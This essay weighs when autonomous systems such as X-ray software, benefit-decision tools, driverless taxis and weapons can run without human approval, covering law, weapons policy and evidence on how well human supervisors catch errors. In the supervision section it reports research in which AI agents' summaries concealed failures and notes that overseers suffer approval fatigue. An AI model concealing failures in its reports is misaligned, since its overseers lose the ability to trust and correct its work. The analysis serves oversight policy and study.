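The underwater survey is as easy a case as it looks, but the answers depend on what the vehicle is used for. If a navy fits the same vehicle with an explosive charge and sends it to find divers, every answer in the row changes.

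In the X-ray case, software issues the final report on images that it classes as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to a radiologist. The report describes the patient's lungs and makes no judgement about what the patient deserves. Mistakes are hard to reverse, because a patient with a missed tumour receives a letter saying that all is well and so has no reason to ask for a second opinion. The right to contest the result is therefore least useful to the patients who need it most, so the central question is how often the software misses disease, which trials can measure. Some patients may still want a doctor to look at the image, and a hospital can let them opt out.

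Benefit claims are harder, because it isn't always clear what a mistake would be. Suppose a woman leaves her job to care for her father, and the rules deny benefits to anyone who left work without good reason. An auditor can check how often the software is right about whether a claimant's savings are below the limit, because that is a matter of fact. But an authorised official has some discretion over whether caring for her father is a good reason. There is no list of correct answers to such questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate, and "perfect performance" has no clear meaning.

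Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. Benefit claims come under a separate, looser social code, which allows full automation if nothing about the case calls for an official. An agency could also let software approve claims and send every proposed refusal to a person, since a wrong approval costs the state some money but doesn't leave a claimant unable to pay rent.

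### Where the answers conflict

A benefits office can correct a wrong refusal and pay the arrears, but nobody can reverse a fatal collision. If reversibility were the deciding criterion, governments should automate benefit refusals long before taxis. If the criterion were instead whether a system must judge what people deserve, taxis would be the better candidate, because driving requires no such judgement.

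The questions serve different purposes, which resolves most of the conflict. Those about intent, judgement and perfect performance determine whether evidence of safety can be enough at all. Those about reversal and consent mostly affect how much evidence an authority should demand and what remedies it should provide. Evidence of safety can therefore justify permitting driverless taxis, but it must be very strong because their worst harms are permanent. Such evidence, however strong, is not enough to justify leaving discretionary refusals to an autonomous system.

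Permitting such uses depends on treating consent as something that can be outweighed, which is most open to challenge in driving. A driverless taxi can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with it. Many people still class this as a safety question, for fairly good reasons. Nobody intends the collision, so it is a failure at the task, and better engineering makes it rarer. The pedestrian already faces a similar risk from human drivers, and she didn't consent to that either. Legislators permit driving on everyone's behalf, with licences, traffic rules and compulsory insurance, because there would be no cars if each pedestrian had a veto. If driverless taxis lower her risk, refusing them because she hasn't consented leaves her with a larger risk that she also hasn't consented to.

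The best reply is that her own risk may rise even though the average falls. If human drivers in a city kill 20 people a year, 2 of them wheelchair users, and driverless cars would kill 10, 5 of them wheelchair users, the change would save ten lives a year but leave wheelchair users worse off. Nobody could honestly tell them that it was for their benefit. The risk may also be less reciprocal, because most drivers walk or cycle some of the time and so bear some of the risk that drivers create, whereas a taxi company's shareholders may live on another continent.

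This reply succeeds against anyone who considers only total harm. But it mainly shows that the authority needs better evidence, which counts harms separately for the groups most at risk, and a rule against making any of those groups much worse off. A pedestrian could still object to any risk from a machine, even if that risk is smaller than the one she faces now. It is hard to see why her objection should outweigh the lives of the other people the machine would save.

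### Objections that evidence can meet

Weapons are the clearest contrast, because both kinds of objection apply to them and people often run the two together. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, help to separate them. They give the human who controls a weapon three roles, based on the law of war, responsibility and human dignity:

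- As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack.
- As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone whom the law can hold responsible.
- As a "moral agency enactor", the person makes sure that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes the decision to kill.

The objection that autonomous weapons need human control as a fail-safe is about reliability. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger and engineers could program them to hold fire in doubtful cases. He also named serious obstacles, such as building sensors and software that can tell combatants from civilians better than people can. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from these obstacles that, in many situations, current and foreseeable weapons perform worse than a well-trained and conscientious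 soldier. Realistic trials could prove this wrong for a particular weapon in particular conditions, and the objection would then no longer apply to that use.

Accountability is partly a matter of principle. A more accurate weapon creates fewer responsibility gaps, but the gaps that remain are just as deep.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put a version of the dignity objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The objection is that killing is tolerable, if ever, only when a person has considered whether this human being should die, and that a machine can't consider that. It applies however well the machine performs, even if it kills only lawful targets.

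Sceptics of the dignity objection answer that artillery shells and landmines also kill people whom nobody has looked at, and that being shot by a terrified conscript isn't obviously more dignified. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an artillery officer has at least decided that an attack on that trench, at that hour, is justified. A weapon that searches a district for hours leaves much of that decision to software. The objection therefore seems stronger the more that happens between the last human decision and the attack. Reasonable people will weigh it differently, and accident statistics won't settle the disagreement.

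Asking critics what test result would change their minds helps show which kind of objection they hold. Suppose a critic says that autonomous weapons confuse farmers with fighters. If they would still oppose a weapon that never made that mistake, they also have a principled objection, and more trials won't satisfy them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control by default, with exceptions for specific weapons and uses. States could make an exception only by international agreement that less control would still fulfil all three roles. Evidence of reliability would help to win an exception but would not be enough by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that nobody has challenged the autonomy of defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome in international forums, since those systems are for use against objects, not people. They are more worried about the Harpy NG, an Israeli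 munition that can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack, during which time civilians may come into range.

### Weapons policy in the United States

American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The American government has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people can exercise enough judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

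The rest of the 2023 text is close to the demonstrated-safety approach. Developers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends, or else fall back to breaking off or asking an operator for input. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials review a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. But the directive sets no figure for how rare failures must be, and it treats the choice of a human target as one more function to test. Someone who objects only on grounds of reliability could accept that structure and argue about the standard of proof, but the structure does little to answer the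 dignity objection.

The policy is moving toward more autonomy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The armed forces had already revised their targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says a new chapter describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible, since the chapter is about the future and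 the official was describing the present.

One supplier, the AI company Anthropic, wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use the technology in any way it considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

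### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, but have never agreed on what the term means. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare the American definition with a British one that required a system to understand "higher level intent". The British definition excluded every existing weapon, while the American one arguably covers landmines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that there was still no agreement this July.

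In early September, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft text. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying the Washington Post, lists a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that a person check certain targets before a strike. The ethics clause and the human check addressed objections of principle. An approach based on demonstrated safety would require at least predictability and reliability, so the draft satisfied neither those who object on principle nor those who would permit weapons shown to be safe.

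The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* describes the result as a softened agreement.

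The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. This proposal separates the two kinds of objection, because a manufacturer could avoid the first ban by proving that its weapon is predictable, but no proof would exempt a weapon that directly targets people.

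### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. For civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to do the following:

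- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. The article makes one exception, for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for some police, border and asylum work.

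These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

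The EU AI Act leaves cars, aircraft and some marine equipment to their own safety legislation, so Article 14, on human oversight, does not bind their makers directly. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when writing new rules under that legislation. In effect, EU law already treats driverless taxis as a matter of product safety.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers the automated refusal of a benefit claim, but hardly a self-driving taxi's decision to brake. The right applies however accurate the system is, so it addresses more than the reliability of these decisions.

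The right has exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. So the GDPR often allows human control on request, after the decision, instead of requiring it for every decision. It is stricter about health data, which could matter for the X-ray software if a "normal" report counts as a significant decision.

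Having a person nominally make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### What practitioners expect

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April about how their organisations come to trust generative AI. The study is mainly about software engineering and is far too small to represent any industry, but two of the interviews illustrate the difference between the two kinds of objection.

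One respondent, a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy sector, supports keeping a human in the loop at the start and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. He described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop. He blamed the missing tests rather than the autonomy. Practitioners in educational technology and enterprise software expected a similar move from approving outputs to monitoring them, but human review was still the normal practice among respondents, and a retail bank required it for all its AI systems.

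The other respondent works on defence surveillance. His country's law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, and Bosch and colleagues report that this prevents his organisation from having humans only monitor the system, however capable the technology is. Better test results would not remove that obstacle, but he thought an active conflict might, because he expected the law to change quickly once his country was in one.

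## What human supervisors add to safety, and what they cost

Removing a machine's human supervisor does not reduce safety if the supervisor was preventing little harm, or causing as much as they prevented. How much harm a supervisor prevents or causes depends on the person, the machine and the task, and lawmakers have often assumed it instead of measuring it.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

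Suppose the software that issues final reports on chest X-rays it classes as normal does this for 10,000 images and is wrong about 1% of them, missing disease in 100 patients. The hospital then has a radiologist check every image, and she catches 40% of the errors, leaving 60. She also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct reports, so 99 healthy patients come back for a scan they don't need. The hospital now has 60 + 99 = 159 wrong results instead of 100, which raises the error rate from 1% to 1.59%.

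In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the radiologist, the left side is 0.4% and the right side is 0.99%. Rearranging gives *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*), so at her rates she helps only if the machine is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. The same person can be a good check on a poor machine and a bad check on a good one:

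| Machine's error rate | Error rate with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 1.59% |
| 0.1% | 1.06% |

To correct as many errors as she introduces when reviewing the machine with a 1% error rate, she would have to catch 99% of its errors, or wrongly overturn no more than about one correct report in 250.

But this condition counts every error as equally bad, which is clearly wrong here. The radiologist finds 40 patients with undetected disease but causes 99 unnecessary scans. Her work does more good than harm if a missed disease is more than about two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary scan (99 ÷ 40), and most patients would put the ratio far higher. A hospital that looked only at the overall error rate would dismiss her by mistake. It could also mistakenly keep a reviewer who does more harm than good, if the machine's errors are trivial and the reviewer's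 are grave.

The condition also treats the catch rate as fixed. That rate may fall as the machine improves, since someone who hasn't seen an error for a month will probably look less carefully. The condition leaves out her time too, which at a minute per image is 167 hours.

The hospital could instead ask her to check only the images where the software's confidence is lowest. Suppose 500 such images contain 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate among them is 12%, far above her break-even point. At the same rates as before, she would catch 24 errors and add about 4, which would reduce the total to about 80 in a twentieth of the time. She might do worse, because those images are probably the hard ones. She would also never see the other 40 errors, which the software made with higher confidence.

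### How supervision fails

When a reviewer misses most errors, the cause is often too little time rather than laziness or poor training. Someone supervising an autonomous taxi has almost no time to act when it is about to hit a cyclist, but slower work has the same problem when there is enough of it. A benefits officer who must approve 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions using tools such as a browser or a code terminal, also create a great deal to review. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent generates plans, reasoning and commands faster than its user can meaningfully read them.

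More time doesn't help someone who lacks the information to see what went wrong. A user who reads only an agent's summary of its own work can find only the errors that show in the summary, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. People can also badly misjudge how reliable a machine is. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

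The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and an operator who seldom runs the process by hand also loses track of what state it is in. As automation improves, the operator gets less practice, and the situations that still require them to act are likely to be more unusual.

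Some recent evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, studied doctors at several centres who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. Once the doctors were used to the AI, they found precancerous growths less often without it than they had before. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres may explain the decline.

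Automation bias can make supervisors miss errors even when they have the time, information and skill to catch them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight-monitoring task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed wrong advice that other instruments contradicted (errors of commission). The aid was primitive by today's standards, so the experiment doesn't show how often modern systems fail. It is better evidence of how people behave, and Green reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself.

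Some supervisors approve requests without assessing them. Coding agents ask permission so often that users stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers in a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are usually sensible, but they miss any error that the tests don't cover. Developers also want the task finished, which gives them a reason not to check too closely.

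Mitchell and colleagues worry that this problem could reinforce itself. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and a company trains its next model on those approvals, that model will write more such summaries and its users will have even less information to judge by. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has measured.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and some of it is self-reported. A critic might also say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and its user has to keep up with a plan as it unfolds. This difference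 is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

### Experiments on people and AI together

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested how well people use an algorithm's risk scores. They noted that people now make many decisions with a model's advice, but that few researchers had studied how people and models interact. Their participants, who were laypeople rather than judges or bankers, made predictions about pretrial release and financial lending. In a later review of this and similar work, Green concludes that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

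Those departures can also be unfair. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, participants were 36.4% more likely to raise a defendant's risk above the algorithm's score if the defendant was Black, and 21.5% less likely to lower it. Seeing the scores also made participants more averse to risk, according to the summary of a related NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release a defendant, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

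It is hard to tell how many of the judges' overrides are mistakes, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. A randomised trial helps only if it includes the right comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which a judge received risk scores for a random subset of first hearings. The trial can show whether the scores improve the judge's decisions. But before removing a supervisor, a regulator needs to know how much the judge improves on the algorithm, which is much harder to estimate from this trial because the algorithm never decided alone.

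In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

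| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

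People usually did better with AI than alone, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two, except where people outperformed the AI. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, illustrates both outcomes with AI of the same accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. To get from 73% to 90%, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred images, or 63% of them. Participants apparently knew enough about birds to tell when the AI was wrong, but were not good enough at spotting fake reviews to do the same there.

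These experiments mostly involved AI from before the current generation, but the pattern has lasted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI only, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes that included AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the numbers warrant some caution. The analysis also excludes preprints, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

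In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which gives some support to dividing up the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance. The new result is a correlation, but it is consistent with the calculation for the radiologist who checks only doubtful images.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 data. In the 2026 data, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. Yet Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations. These findings can both be true, because if a machine is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will raise their average score while making them worse at catching its errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising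 lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers from 2024, points to feedback as a possible solution. Explanations went with gains when participants also learned whether their answers had been right, and with losses when they didn't. Many real supervisors, such as the judge who jails a defendant, never get that feedback.

The experiments support removing supervisors only to the extent that they resemble real supervision. A machine that beats a human benchmark is, almost by definition, in the group where adding a person made results worse. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. A ship's crew that lets an underwater vehicle run and occasionally aborts a dive has a different role, and may wrongly overturn far fewer good decisions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against requiring people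 to approve each decision of a machine that outperforms them, but much weaker evidence against having someone who can stop it.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required anyone to test beforehand how well people and the algorithm worked together. The survey predates the final text of the EU AI Act.

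An untested safeguard can do harm by making a bad machine acceptable. Detroit's police chief admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, yet officers kept using it and had investigators check the matches. Police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly false. Green argues that they shouldn't have been using the system at all, even though the break-even condition implies that a machine so often wrong badly needs a reviewer.

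He finds a similar confusion in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, someone has to show that it changes sentences for the better.

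Green proposes a two-stage process in which an agency must first justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it. The agency must rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must show by experiment that this improves decisions, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who will do the job. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does.

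In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm until they approve. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent for surveillance technology.

This holds supervisors to the same standard that the demonstrated-safety approach sets for machines. The standard is demanding, but parts of it take little effort to apply. A company can plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewer finds, as airport security managers do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer finds 80 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is about 40%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. To estimate the false-override rate, someone else has to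 re-examine a sample of the decisions the reviewer overturned.

Planted errors are ones somebody has already thought of, so catching them is little evidence that a reviewer would catch a failure nobody expected.

### Failures that averages hide

Someone who defends human supervision can accept all these experiments and still want a person present for cases nobody tested. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of a handful of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, which nobody had built into the system. Catching one such error can outweigh the harm from many thousands of needless overrides. But human judgment also fails, as it did when American pilots over Iraq shot down their own army's helicopters.

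Some more systematic evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff see an algorithm's estimate of how likely a child is to be removed from home, and then decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied their decisions when the scores were wrong, and Green, who is generally sceptical of oversight, concedes that staff were able to override many of the errors. They could do this probably because they also knew what the caller had told them. Supervisors seem to be most useful when they have information the machine lacks, and less useful when they only review the same data.

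Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument from novelty to AI agents. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list in advance every sequence of actions that might go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs. They say companies should therefore support supervisors with rest breaks, regular practice without AI, and a requirement to record their own judgment before they see the AI's output. They agree with Bainbridge about the problem with human supervision, but not with those who would remove the supervisor because of it.

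But supervisors can sometimes catch a novel failure without checking each decision. Suppose a faulty update makes the X-ray software class every image as normal for one day. That is under 0.3% of the year's images, so the annual error rate hardly changes, but every sick patient scanned that day is wrongly told their X-ray is normal. A radiologist who saw only the running totals would probably notice by mid-morning that nobody seemed to be ill, and could switch the software off. Stopping a machine also takes less practised skill than taking over its work, so Bainbridge's objection has less force here. Rare failures are therefore a reason to keep someone who watches the results and has the authority to stop the system. They are a reason to check individual cases only where one unusual case could do great harm without affecting the totals, and where the reviewer has a realistic chance of recognising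 it.

Supervisors may also preserve people's ability to challenge decisions that affect them. An official who approves a refusal in 72 seconds without hearing from the claimant does little to preserve it. A right to human review afterwards is better, but Green objects that it puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that the people affected by an AI system often neither operate it nor authorised its use, so they need their own ways to be notified, challenge decisions and obtain remedies. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

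An agency could have officials hear appeals instead of approving every claim, and tell each claimant how to appeal. This would probably serve most claimants better, because officials would have more time and would hear the claimant's side. Appeals can't help a patient whose tumour the software missed, so any check in her case has to happen before the report goes out.

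## How safe is safe enough

An authority that lets a machine run without someone approving its decisions should choose the required level of safety before it looks at the evidence. If it chooses afterwards, the developer can propose whichever comparison makes the machine look best. There are five main kinds of standard:

- Average human: the system causes no more harm per mile, hour or patient than people do on average at the same task.
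- Competent and careful human: the system is at least as safe as someone who is skilled, sober and paying attention.
- Positive risk balance: there is less harm in total with the system in use than there would be without it. A German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars in 2017.
- Reasonably practicable: the developer has reduced the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
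- Absolute rate: harm stays below a fixed figure, however well or badly people do the job.

### One fleet, several verdicts

Suppose drivers in a city cover 4 billion kilometres a year and kill 40 people, and that driverless cars would kill 20 people over the same distance.

| Victims | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 20 | 3 |
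| Pedestrians | 12 | 5 |
| Cyclists | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

Human drivers therefore cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, and the driverless cars cause 5. Suppose that competent and careful drivers do 80% of the driving but cause only 12 of the 40 deaths. They would then cause 3.75 deaths per billion kilometres (12 in 3.2 billion), and the city would have 15 deaths a year if everyone drove like them. Suppose also that a better sensor would prevent 8 of the 12 cyclist deaths and cost the company £2 million a year.

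| Standard | Threshold | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 10 deaths per billion km | Pass (5) | Pass (3) |
| Competent and careful human | 3.75 deaths per billion km | Fail (5) | Pass (3) |
| Positive risk balance | 40 deaths a year | Pass (20) | Pass (12) |
| Reasonably practicable | No worthwhile precaution left out | Fail | Pass, if the sensor was the last one |
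| Absolute rate, borrowed from aviation | 10 fatal accidents a year | Fail (20) | Fail (12) |
| No group worse off | 8 cyclist deaths a year | Fail (12) | Pass (4) |

The last row is a condition that none of the five standards contains. A regulator who used only the average human standard or the positive risk balance standard would approve the fleet without the sensor, and four more cyclists would die each year than before.

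Those two standards agree here only because the driverless cars replaced every trip and nobody travelled more. Cheap rides might attract people who used to walk or take the train. If the distance driven rose to 9 billion kilometres, the cars would kill 45 people a year, more than human drivers did, although each kilometre would be half as dangerous. Conversely, a driverless taxi that causes 12 deaths per billion kilometres is worse than the average human driver, but it would save lives if it replaced only the trips of the city's careless and impaired drivers. Those drivers cause 28 deaths in 0.8 billion kilometres, or 35 per billion.

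"Reasonably practicable" is a phrase from British safety law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about a miner's death, that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The sensor costs £250,000 for each death it prevents, and British officials value preventing a road death at more than £2 million, so the company would have to fit it. But this standard sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous machine would pass if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds a ceiling, treating a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable.

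The best-known absolute rate is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. People often quote it as if it covered the whole aircraft, but it applies to each way in which the aircraft's systems could fail. EASA's guidance on large aeroplanes gives the derivation:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. New designs should do no worse.
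3. Engineers assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally between them. This gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

At an average of 40 kilometres an hour, the city's driving takes 100 million hours a year. The limit for a single failure would allow one fatal accident from that cause every ten years, while the limit for all system failures together would allow ten a year, the figure in the table. A taxi company that promised "aviation-level safety" could mean either limit. The absolute rate itself came from a comparison with older aircraft. A fixed figure is most useful for jobs people can't do at all, such as balancing a power grid in milliseconds, because there is no human record to compare the system with.

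### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles, which an international forum of vehicle regulators approved in June 2026, use the second kind of standard. They require the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The system must also be free from unreasonable risk, a requirement that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in the January draft. The two requirements are separate because a fleet can match a good driver overall and still have a fault that would be easy to fix.

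UN News (2026) shortened the standard to "a competent human driver", omitting "careful". The UK government points out that the average includes people who can drive well but don't always take care, and people who are distracted or drunk. Careful drivers are therefore harder to match than competent ones.

The draft does not define this driver numerically. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

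The manufacturer therefore has to explain what it means by a competent and careful driver. In May, Britain proposed wording for the accompanying guidance that would let manufacturers do this in different ways (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A reference-driver approach compares the system with a model of a good driver or with data on real ones. A behaviour-based approach identifies what good drivers do and checks whether the system does it. A revised proposal (in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*) adds that neither approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting any data on human drivers.

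The choice matters when, for example, a child runs out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, the car covers about 10 metres in that time and needs another 13 metres to stop, so it would hit the child at roughly 25 kilometres an hour. A driverless car that hit her at 20 would do better than the reference driver. But an assessor who looked at behaviour would ask why the car was travelling at 50 past a row of parked vans. At 30 kilometres an hour, even the reference driver would have stopped within 11 metres.

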